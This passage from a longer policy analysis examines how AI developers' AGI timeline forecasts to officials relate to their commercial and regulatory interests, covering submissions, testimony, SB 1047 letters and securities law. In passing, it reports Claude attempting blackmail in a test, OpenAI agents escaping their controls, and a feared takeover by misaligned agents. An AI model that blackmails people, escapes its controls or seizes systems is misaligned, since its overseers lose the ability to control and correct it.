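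In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). This is weak evidence against the fundraising motive. A company that talked up AGI mainly to sell shares would have had good reason to go ahead. But Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that the real reason OpenAI and Anthropic want a slowdown could be how fast they are spending investors' money, and a company that expected a poor price would also postpone a sale. Their explanation fits Anthropic less well, because it was preparing its own share sale when Amodei called for slower development and had just had two profitable quarters (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

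### Power, chips and government customers

A short AGI timeline can make ordinary government procedures look too slow. Transmission lines, for example, can take ten years or more to complete, so a short timeline gives officials a reason to shorten reviews and perhaps to help pay for the lines.

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that replied, according to Just Security. In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) forecast that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and made the following requests. The gains and costs are inferred from each party's position.

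| What Anthropic requested | Who would gain | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, with faster permits and possibly federal money and land | All developers working in the US, and energy companies | Taxpayers, and communities with less time to object |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | US developers with Chinese competitors | Nvidia, and chip buyers abroad |
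| AI tools throughout the federal government | Anthropic and others selling such tools | Agencies that pay for them |
| Government capacity to test models for national-security risks | The public and the security agencies | Taxpayers, and developers if testing became compulsory |
| Security clearances, shared intelligence and new security standards | Leading laboratories | Laboratories that have to meet the standards |
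| Better statistics on AI and employment | Policymakers and researchers | Statistical agencies |

Anthropic asked for roughly as much new power capacity for AI alone as the United States adds in a normal year. It projected that by 2027 training one leading model would take about five gigawatts, and multiplied this across the main developers. The United States added 51 gigawatts in 2024, according to figures that OpenAI later sent to the same office.

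This request depends less on the AGI forecast than on projections of how large training runs will become and how much power serving customers will take. An official who accepted those projections but thought AGI was twenty years away would have much the same reason to approve the power stations. If powerful AI arrived in late 2026, much of the new supply would come too late to help build it, though it could help run it.

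Anthropic would gain more directly from government purchasing. The company wanted the administration to identify every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, which covers most office work, and to add AI to it. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, repeated the proposal to a House committee in June, describing it as giving every government worker an AI-powered assistant (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He also wanted agencies to buy directly from AI laboratories, because intermediaries add 4 to 24 months.

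Export controls divide the industry. Anthropic wanted to extend them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. It also wanted to lower the limit of 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, that buyers in many countries could order without review. The controls handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors at little direct cost to Anthropic, which buys computing power and doesn't sell chips, but they reduce Nvidia's sales. A short AGI timeline strengthens Anthropic's case for the controls, so Nvidia has an interest in officials thinking that AGI is far off.

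The White House's July 2025 plan met many of Anthropic's requests on permitting and purchasing. Anthropic welcomed this in its public response but objected to the administration's decision to let H20 sales resume. A company that only wanted favours would have had reason to keep quiet. The objection suggests that Anthropic cared about the export controls themselves, but it doesn't show whether its reasons were commercial or related to security.

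The request for testing is the one least well explained by a wish to win public help. Anthropic accepted that the government should require developers like itself to test their models if there were evidence of critical national-security risks, and it volunteered that its newest model was becoming better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. Some organisations with nothing to sell also told the White House to expect rapid progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wrote that the capabilities arriving during Trump's term would be even greater than those of the past several years. That is a much weaker claim than a forecast of powerful AI, and a group that campaigns on AI policy has its own reason to make the subject seem urgent. Still, it shows that some warnings of this kind can be explained without a company's interests.

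### How Anthropic's hedge weakened

If a company slants its forecasts to win support, its wording should become more definite when it is asking for something. In October 2024, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. Five months later, Anthropic sent its submission to the White House and published a summary on its website.

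| Date | Speaker and audience | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, to the public | "could come as early as 2026", or take "much longer" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House (introduction) | "will be built during this Administration" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House (definition of powerful AI) | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, on its website | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" |
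| June 2025 | Clark, to a House committee | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, on the finished plan | "in the coming years" |
| December 2025 | Chhabra, to senators | "will be built during this Administration" |
| January 2026 | Amodei, to the public | perhaps "1–2 years away", perhaps "considerably further out" |

The phrase "as early as 2026" commits Amodei to very little, but someone who "expects" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 should think it will probably arrive within that window of less than a year. The website summary therefore turned an early possibility into a central forecast. It also left out most of 2027, which the submission had included, and Amodei's warning that powerful AI could take much longer.

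The summary introduced the forecast with the words "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes", but Amodei's October essay contains no such forecast. Anthropic's website cited two products the company had just released, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, as further signs that powerful AI would come soon. This new evidence might have justified more confidence, but it can't explain why the summary misstated what Amodei had written.

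The two statements in the submission are compatible. "During this Administration" covers the period until January 2029, and someone could consistently put the chance of powerful AI at 95% by then and 20% by the end of 2026. However, a busy official who read only the introduction and the conclusion would have seen powerful AI predicted with certainty in both.

Anthropic's submission to the White House also set a slightly lower standard than Amodei's definition, requiring a model only to match a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, not to be smarter than one. Its list of properties left out the millions of fast copies in his definition, though Anthropic kept his phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which implies many copies.

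Anthropic put the most specific claim on a public page and a more careful one in the formal submission, so deliberate exaggeration aimed at officials is not the best explanation for the website's wording. A staff member shortening a long document could have dropped the hedge by accident. Motivated belief is also possible, since people are less likely to notice an error that suits them. The wording also did not become steadily more confident. Clark went back to "could" in June, and Amodei restored his caveat in January 2026, although Chhabra had used the unhedged sentence only weeks before.

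### OpenAI's requests with and without AGI

OpenAI sent its submission to the White House a week after Anthropic sent its own. In it, Lehane (2025) wrote that America's AI sector "approaches" AGI, but gave no date or definition. He asked the government to protect companies from state AI laws, to preserve their ability to train on copyrighted material, to support data centres with tax credits, loans and guarantees, and to buy more AI.

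OpenAI's submission used bolder language than its public version, the reverse of Anthropic's. Lehane told the White House that people must have the freedom to "access and benefit from AGI", but the summary on the company's website replaced "AGI" with "AI as it advances" (OpenAI, 2025). We would expect this difference if OpenAI wanted to win government help, although one changed phrase is weak evidence.

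In May, Altman told the Senate that he was confident AGI would arrive before Trump left office. By October, OpenAI was asking for far more. Lehane (2025) urged the White House to set a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, about twice what the country had added in 2024. He also proposed extending a manufacturing tax credit to AI servers and data centres, and offering grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers in the supply chain. He argued for these measures without forecasting AGI, citing jobs, Chinese competition and an internal OpenAI analysis, which found that the first $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic growth over three years.

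OpenAI left out its AGI forecast when it sought the most public help, which counts against the view that it forecasts AGI chiefly to obtain such help. The company may have judged that arguments about jobs and China would be more persuasive to this administration. If so, an AGI date is one of several arguments OpenAI can use, and it can make its case without one.

### The race with China

A company that wants officials to treat it as a national champion gains by making AGI seem imminent and China's laboratories seem close behind, because a race is urgent only if both are true. It can then use this argument to support requests that have little to do with when AGI will arrive.

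Lehane wrote in his March submission that the American lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing", and that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He argued that state laws would help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He also said the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American ones lost the right to train on copyrighted works. OpenAI was defending copyright lawsuits at the time, so it would have wanted that right however far away AGI was.

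In his May testimony, Altman wrote that the future could be almost unimaginably bright, but only if American-led AI prevailed over an authoritarian version. The other witnesses were Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reports that all four urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects and fundraising. AMD sells chips and CoreWeave sells computing capacity, so both profit from a building boom whether or not it leads to AGI.

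The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, told the hearing that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, the same year Lehane had used. Clark testified the following month to a committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Both companies were making an argument their audiences already accepted, so it is hard to tell whether the executives created the sense of a race or adapted to it.

Clark's testimony is the best evidence against a simple version of this motive, because he made China look weaker than he could have. On some public tests, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appeared to be approaching the best American models. But Clark told the committee that in Anthropic's own tests, both versions of R1 were about six months behind when they came out. On one task, speeding up the training of another AI model, the updated R1 achieved a median improvement of 8.5%, compared with 200% for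 Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced human engineer. The one exception he reported was a set of very hard questions about biological weapons, on which R1 did better than Anthropic's latest models.

A six-month gap is also a convenient finding for Anthropic. It flatters the company's models, and a lead that small could be lost, which supports the case for export controls. Clark also volunteered that Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in an extreme test. This admission went against Anthropic's interest, but it concerned danger rather than timelines. He then connected it to competition with China, arguing that America could manage such a risk at home but not in China.

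OpenAI and Anthropic also cited the same race in support of different export policies. A January 2025 export rule had sorted countries into three tiers, with the fewest restrictions on the top tier. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into that tier and remove national caps on computing power. It was about to offer data-centre partnerships around the world, so looser rules suited its plans. Anthropic wanted to tighten the limits on the middle tier. Both companies expected the technology within a few years, so their commercial positions explain this difference better than their forecasts do.

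### Regulatory moats and coordination

Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If a licence and its audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. An established developer might therefore welcome strict rules, and predicting that AGI is near would help make them seem necessary before its rivals have grown.

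Critics making this charge often begin with Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate for a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those capable of causing serious harm. If OpenAI was using AGI to justify rules that would keep out competitors, its calls for licensing should have grown more insistent as its forecasts grew more confident, but they weakened. At the May 2025 hearing, where Altman forecast AGI within the presidential term, he and the other three executives urged a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. A senator asked whether the industry needed the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to support the development of standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records that the other three said yes and Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The change of president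 may explain his shift, since an administration hostile to regulation was unlikely to create a licensing agency. If so, OpenAI was adjusting its requests to the politics rather than steadily trying to keep out competitors.

Many of the disputed rules would also have done little to protect large AI developers from competitors. Lehane's submission cited SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example of the state regulation that companies needed protection from. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened OpenAI and spared most start-ups. In its response to the Action Plan, Anthropic wanted public safety reporting from "leading AI model developers", a group that includes Anthropic. It also opposed blocking state AI laws if the federal government failed to act, whereas OpenAI, which had similar timelines, had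 asked for such laws to be blocked.

A law that exempts small firms could still favor established companies, because a growing company eventually crosses the threshold. Anthropic observed that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks. A law requiring similar frameworks would cost them little, while a well-funded newcomer without one would have to spend more.

One of the proposals in OpenAI's submission more likely to protect it from competitors concerned government purchasing, not safety. Lehane wanted a faster route through the federal security approval that AI tools need, which took 12 to 18 months. One criterion he suggested was that a company have its own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. A small company that builds good software on someone else's model would not meet that criterion.

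By September 2026, critics had shifted to accusing AI companies of trying to limit competition. Amodei had called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea within hours. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that leading companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse", and Wimbish and Dayen describe the industry's plans for a joint standards body as "cartelization".

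A moat keeps small companies out, whereas members of a cartel agree to compete less with one another. A limit that applied only to the most advanced models could help smaller developers catch up, but it would also spare the leaders an expensive race. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots made the cartel argument in a lawsuit filed that month. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that customers get less for their money when progress is slower than it would be under competition. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

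Amodei's argument for coordination relied more on the danger of AI than on a date for AGI. He worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and such a takeover would not require AGI as most companies define it. He also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which a company seeking only a cartel would not need to do. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei made the proposal, so a slowdown might help preserve its lead. But it would restrain Anthropic most if the limits applied to the most capable models.

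### The hype critique

Some scholars object to the promise of AGI itself as well as to companies' particular requests. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power, described AGI in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* as an argument that companies use to end all other arguments. If a machine will soon cure diseases and fix the climate, complaints about the problems AI causes now can seem petty. The researcher Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, also writing in 2025, called AGI "deep hype", meaning overpromising that lasts for many years because the promised technology is too vague and uncertain for any single failure to discredit it. He argues that stories about the future make a technology that doesn't exist seem desirable and urgent, and so attract money and political attention.

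The documents support part of this critique. Altman said he was confident of reaching a milestone that he called weakly defined in the same statement, and Clark used the word "could," so his forecast can never be plainly wrong. But both men named dates only a few years away, which is risky for anyone trying to sustain a promise for decades. The critique also applies to sincere forecasts, which can crowd out other subjects as much as cynical ones can. Officials can object to that without deciding what the forecaster believes.

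The usefulness of a forecast to a company is only weak evidence that the company doesn't believe it, and critics go too far when they treat it as more. Suppose an official starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Every insincere company would make requests alongside its forecast, but perhaps 90% of sincere ones would too, because a company that really expects AGI soon needs power stations and has reason to worry about China. On those assumptions, the requests lower the probability that the company is sincere only from 50% to about 47%. Evidence five times as likely to come from an insincere company as from a sincere one, such as a private memo with a much later date, would lower it from 50% to about 17%.

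In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explained that his company, Anthropic, had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists. He also thought it was "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", investors' slang for promoting what you already own. Five months later, Anthropic told the White House that AI would transform government and that every federal office should use it. Amodei may well have believed both claims, but an official reading the submission could not tell whether he did.

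## Reasons to say AGI is far off, or to give no date

A forecast that AGI is near can help a developer get a grid connection, but it can also lead governments to regulate the developer. Developers therefore have reasons to tell officials that AGI is far off, or to avoid the subject.

### What a near date can cost

The most obvious reason for a developer to avoid predicting AGI soon is to avoid binding rules. An official who expects AGI in three years has more reason to demand licences and tests now than one who expects it in thirty. At the May 2025 Senate hearing, Altman said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, Lima-Strong reports. Two years earlier he had told senators that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so he probably objected more to compulsion and delay than to testing.

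A warning can also increase a company's legal liability. Courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A company that has told a governor in writing that criminals may soon misuse its models can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen such misuse.

If AGI is near and only a few companies can build it, competition authorities have reason to act before those companies become too powerful. Senator Cory Booker told Altman in 2023 that corporate concentration in technology was "really terrifying". Altman answered that few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had benefits because the government would have fewer companies to watch. That answer would worry a competition authority, even though it might reassure a safety regulator.

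A government might also want to control AGI itself. At the same hearing, Senator Peter Welch compared licensing AI systems to licensing nuclear reactors, and Altman called it "a great analogy". But the US government held a monopoly on nuclear technology for years before it licensed any private reactors, and few AI investors would welcome a similar monopoly on AI.

Developers also have political reasons to avoid predicting that AGI is near. Voters who expect to lose their jobs soon may oppose new data centres, and an administration that wants to celebrate AI may resent companies that warn about it. Ted Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by complaining that President Biden's executive order had cast AI as "dangerous and opaque", and that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Some officials have told executives to stop warning about AI, and Anthropic names political risks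 in its S-1, the registration statement for its share sale.

Most of these drawbacks depend on how dangerous AGI seems as well as how near. An official who thinks AGI is close but harmless has little reason to restrict it. A developer can therefore keep the benefits of a near date and avoid many of the drawbacks by playing down what AGI will do. Anyone who looks only for later dates would miss much of the effect of these motives.

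### Altman from 2023 to 2026

If politics shapes what executives tell officials, their statements should change when the politics does. Executives might change the date they give for AGI, their tone (how frightening they make the same prospect sound), or only their emphasis (how much they say about a subject while holding the same position on it). Altman has spoken often enough to compare all three.

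| When and where | Nearness of AGI | Danger and rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Senate | No date; "may take a long time" | Could "go quite wrong"; wants a licensing agency |
| December 2024, New York Times conference | Sooner than most people think | Will matter much less than most people think |
| May 2025, Senate | By January 2029 | Good will outweigh bad "by orders of magnitude"; opposes compulsory vetting |
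| July 2026, interviews | Very near | Main risk is "AI authoritarianism" |
| September 2026, public statements | OpenAI's president speaks of "the AGI era" | Development should slow down |

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman said he wanted licences for the approach of AGI, not for existing models, and that "this may take a long time, I'm not sure" (Hendrix's transcript, 2023). Six days later he and two other OpenAI founders published *Governance of Superintelligence*, which called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. The statements are consistent, because ten years is a long time and "conceivable" is much weaker than "likely", but OpenAI told readers of its website more about its expectations than Altman had told the senators.

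The omission is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation, because Altman was asking for a regulator and a near date would have strengthened his case. He may have been unsure, or may not have wanted to sound alarmist under oath. He also described the danger more mildly in the Senate than elsewhere. He told senators that his worst fear was "significant harm to the world", and two weeks later he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

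By May 2025, Altman was forecasting a much nearer date. In his written testimony, he reminded the committee that Brockman had told it in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, and then predicted that it would arrive within the presidential term. He didn't mention that forecast in his spoken opening remarks. He put his script aside, talked about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis, and said that AI would be at least as big as the internet.

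Altman's tone had changed as well as his emphasis. In 2023 he said that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released "vastly outweigh the risks". In 2025 he extended that reassurance to AGI and devoted three sentences to its dangers, one of which praised OpenAI's testing and transparency. His testimony suited its audience both times. In 2023 Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before, and Senator Richard Blumenthal praised Altman for drawing attention to the pitfalls. In 2025, at a hearing about beating China, Altman faced what Fortune called "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers".

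Altman also began to say that AGI would be less important than people expected. At the New York Times DealBook conference in December 2024, he guessed that it would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". In *The Gentle Singularity*, published the following June, he wrote that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, because people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that they probably would be wildly different in other very important ways. Officials can quote the essay to support either reassurance or urgency.

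In May 2025 Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI would reach AGI by January 2029. In August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". His testimony had already called the term weakly defined, and he didn't withdraw the date, so this wasn't quite a reversal. But it does make it harder to hold him to the forecast, because missing the deadline matters less if AGI has no agreed meaning.

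In July 2026 Altman again brought his date for AGI closer, but he sounded relaxed about it. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙) reports that he said on a podcast that AGI was very near and that the model GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold. Later that month he named "AI authoritarianism", in which a few people or companies control AI, as the biggest current risk. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that he added that whenever people had traded freedom for safety, they had lost out in the long run. He did not oppose all rules, though. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each published a plan that month, all including independent testing and a US-led body.

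In August, Sina's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reported that Altman had admitted AI was changing the world more slowly than he had expected. His claim is about how fast people adopt AI, which can lag well behind AI's capabilities, so it doesn't imply a later date for AGI.

In September, less than seven weeks after his warning about trading freedom for safety, Altman reversed his tone and backed Amodei's call for slower development. He also said safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

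Deference to the White House can't explain this reversal. The administration was still deeply sceptical of regulation, so an executive who only wanted to please officials would have stayed calm. Curi and Fried sum up the administration's position as telling an alarmed industry to regulate itself, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) likewise describes a president and a Congress in no hurry to act. Lehane's explanation was that "the recent jump in capabilities" had made OpenAI "revisit past assumptions".

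OpenAI may also have sounded worried to protect itself. Its agents had been escaping their intended controls, and Republicans and Democrats were increasingly calling for rules. After incidents like these, a company that sounds relaxed looks negligent. The worry may still have been sincere, since the same incidents may have frightened OpenAI's staff.

It is also easier for developers to express alarm than to act on it. People familiar with meetings in Congress told Curi and Fried that lawmakers in both parties were increasingly frustrated with companies that seemed to welcome regulation in general but could be unhelpful with the details. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Senate Commerce Committee talks that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. Developers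 have continued to express alarm, however. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on a single day at the start of December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits.

Amodei's position changed less over the same years. His earliest date for powerful AI moved about a year later between his hopeful essay of October 2024 and his grim one of January 2026. Otherwise he mostly changed his emphasis, and he acknowledged both benefits and dangers throughout.

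### The letters about SB 1047

Many companies wrote about California's SB 1047 within a few months of one another, which allows a different comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to get developers of the most expensive models to adopt plans for preventing catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The companies knew that an official who thought such catastrophes were near would be more likely to support the bill.

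OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on 21 August 2024. In the letter from Anthropic (2024), Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that AI could be seriously misused "in as little as 1-3 years", that Congress would probably not act in time, and that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. In the letter from OpenAI (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon opposed the bill and gave no forecast. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said are regulated mainly by the federal government, and argued that AI should be too.

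Each letter used the time scale that suited its conclusion. Waiting for Congress is risky if danger is one to three years away, but if AI resembles the telephone, there is time to wait. A month later Altman wrote in an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (3,000 days is a little over eight years). OpenAI's letter had left out this prospect, though its chief executive was willing to announce it publicly. Kwon may have thought it irrelevant to whether California or the federal government should make the rules, but Amodei's letter shows why it was relevant. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's complaint that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill.

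Other large companies argued mainly that the bill would harm the AI industry. According to Local News Matters, Google claimed it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta claimed it would deter innovation. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include both companies, went further. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight organisations called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models can't acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. A company can benefit when its trade association plays down a danger, without its own executives having to sign the claim.

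Anthropic's letters show that a developer can use a short timeline to argue against strict rules as well as for them. In July the company wrote that AI would very likely become capable of catastrophic harm "in the near future". Yet Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to drop a proposed new regulator, sharply limit enforcement before any harm occurred, and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It argued that safety methods were changing too fast for the state to prescribe them. In August, after lawmakers had adopted many of its amendments, it suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. By Anthropic's estimates, serious misuse could therefore begin before California was ready to write detailed rules against it.

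Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he called the pace of progress impressive but objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models. None of these developers had told officials in their letters that AGI was decades away. The companies that opposed the bill had argued about costs and jurisdiction, so they didn't have to say when they expected AGI.

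### Who gains from which date

Companies with different businesses gain from different dates, so they should make different forecasts if interest drives what they say.

| Type of company | Gains from a near date | Gains from a far date | Do its statements fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Investment, recruits, public help | Fewer rules | Mostly, but their warnings of danger invite rules |
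| Large diversified companies (Microsoft, Alphabet) | A reason for heavy spending on AI | Protection of existing businesses from new rules | Microsoft's mostly do; Google DeepMind's don't |
| Open-weight developers (Meta, until recently) | Recruits, a reason for heavy spending | Freedom to publish models | Yes, including when Meta's interests changed |
| Chip sellers (Nvidia, AMD) | More orders from customers | Weaker export controls | Partly; they can argue from demand instead |

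Microsoft had a contractual reason to prefer a distant date for AGI. For much of the period from 2023 to 2026, it stood to lose rights to OpenAI's later technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", and in 2026 he rejected Sam Altman's suggestion that it had nearly arrived. Alphabet's incentives also favor a distant date, because it can fund its AI work from advertising and has large businesses to protect from regulators, yet Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years. He may be an exception because he founded DeepMind to build AGI, long before he had Alphabet's interests to consider.

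Meta's interests have changed. It used to publish the weights of its leading models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which let anyone run or modify them. A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, so officials who expected dangerous models soon might have banned the practice. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that in 2024 a Meta executive, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that SB 1047 would place "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". In July 2025, while Meta was recruiting expensive researchers for a new laboratory, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. LeCun's scepticism is harder to attribute to Meta's interests, because he remained sceptical after Zuckerberg changed course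 and after leaving the company.

Chip sellers would do best if their customers thought AGI was near and export officials thought it was far off. They can't easily say both in public, but they can make arguments that don't mention timelines. At the 2025 Senate hearing, Lisa Su of AMD warned that other technologies would take over if foreign buyers couldn't get American ones, and Brad Smith of Microsoft said that the race with China depended most on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Both arguments favour looser export rules regardless of when AGI arrives.

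xAI doesn't fit so neatly. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, and he supported SB 1047 although it would have applied to his own company. The bill would have burdened his rivals too, so his support wasn't purely a sacrifice, but OpenAI was in much the same position and opposed it.

### Did alarm sell?

Warnings about AI can't have been an industry-wide sales strategy, because most of the industry's biggest sellers avoided them. Some critics regard such warnings as a sales technique, since a technology that could end the world must be powerful. If alarm sold AI in general, the companies with the most AI to sell should have used it most, but for years most of their leaders played down the danger. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and in 2023 Nvidia's Jensen Huang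 compared the workings of AI to those of a microwave oven. The exceptions included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk, who was already running one of the world's largest companies when he warned about AI.

The specialist laboratories may still have exaggerated. They needed investors and idealistic recruits more than Amazon did, so raising alarm could have helped them, whereas it would only have brought the large technology companies unwanted regulation. Those companies had their own reasons to play down the danger, so their reassurances are no more trustworthy than the laboratories' warnings. Most of the companies' remarks were about danger, and of those quoted here, only Nadella's was about how soon AGI would come.

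*Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in raising alarms about safety. A critic could now call such warnings an industry habit, but would have to explain why they spread only after models became much more capable, when companies least needed them to convince customers that AI was powerful.

### Why understatement is harder to catch

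A forecast that puts AGI too early is shown to be wrong when its date passes. If nothing resembling AGI exists in January 2029, anyone can quote Altman's testimony back to him. An executive who gave no date avoids this risk. One who gave too late a date can say that progress was surprisingly fast, which is a plausible excuse because many forecasters with no stake in AI have also underestimated it.

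When a developer avoids a subject, there is usually no record of the omission unless somebody points it out. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman answered by talking about jobs. The subject might have been dropped if another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, hadn't pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Few officials have someone present who will point out such an omission, especially in private meetings.

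Officials also can't infer that a company is hiding something when it gives no date for AGI, as they sometimes can when it withholds test results. The company may have no agreed date, or its lawyers may delete forecasts from every letter. Most letters about state bills contain no forecasts, so officials can learn very little from a letter without one.

Developers can conceal their forecasts with vague statements as well as with silence. An executive who thinks there is a 70% chance of AGI within three years can truthfully tell a senator that it "may take a long time", because that leaves a 30% chance that it won't arrive by then. The same executive can call AGI a useless term while planning the company around a precise idea of what its models will soon do.

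Employees who see those plans are best placed to notice the gap. SB 1047 would have protected workers who reported dangers. Anthropic asked lawmakers to limit that protection to reports of false statements about a company's safety plan and failures to follow it, arguing that broader wording could expose trade secrets. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the protections in their long letters. Under Anthropic's wording, an employee who revealed that the company was hiding a much earlier date for AGI would have been protected only if that date appeared in the safety plan.

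## Filings, private records and costly acts as evidence of sincere belief

Officials can check whether a developer believes its own AGI timeline by comparing what its executives tell them with the company's securities filings, private records and spending. An executive is unlikely to face consequences for giving a senator a misleading date, but investors can sue over misleading statements. The executive may also have written something different to a co-founder years earlier, and has to decide how much money to stake on the forecast.

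### Forecasts that investors can sue over

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the final version contains a false statement about something important, or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and bankers can escape liability by showing that they checked the statements with proper care.

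A 1995 US law gives companies a "safe harbour" against investors' lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, mainly if the forecasts carry meaningful warnings. It covers only companies that already report regularly to the SEC, and it expressly excludes initial public offerings. Investors in a company going public have no public record of its past forecasts to judge it by, and its owners have an unusually strong reason to exaggerate. In an initial public offering, Anthropic could still argue in court that its warnings stopped a forecast from misleading anyone, but it couldn't claim the automatic protection available to Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, whose shares already trade.

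A forecast of AGI is an opinion, and the Supreme Court explained how the law treats opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company that writes "we believe" is also stating a fact about its beliefs, so the statement is false if the company doesn't hold the opinion. An honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion, such as that it never asked a lawyer.

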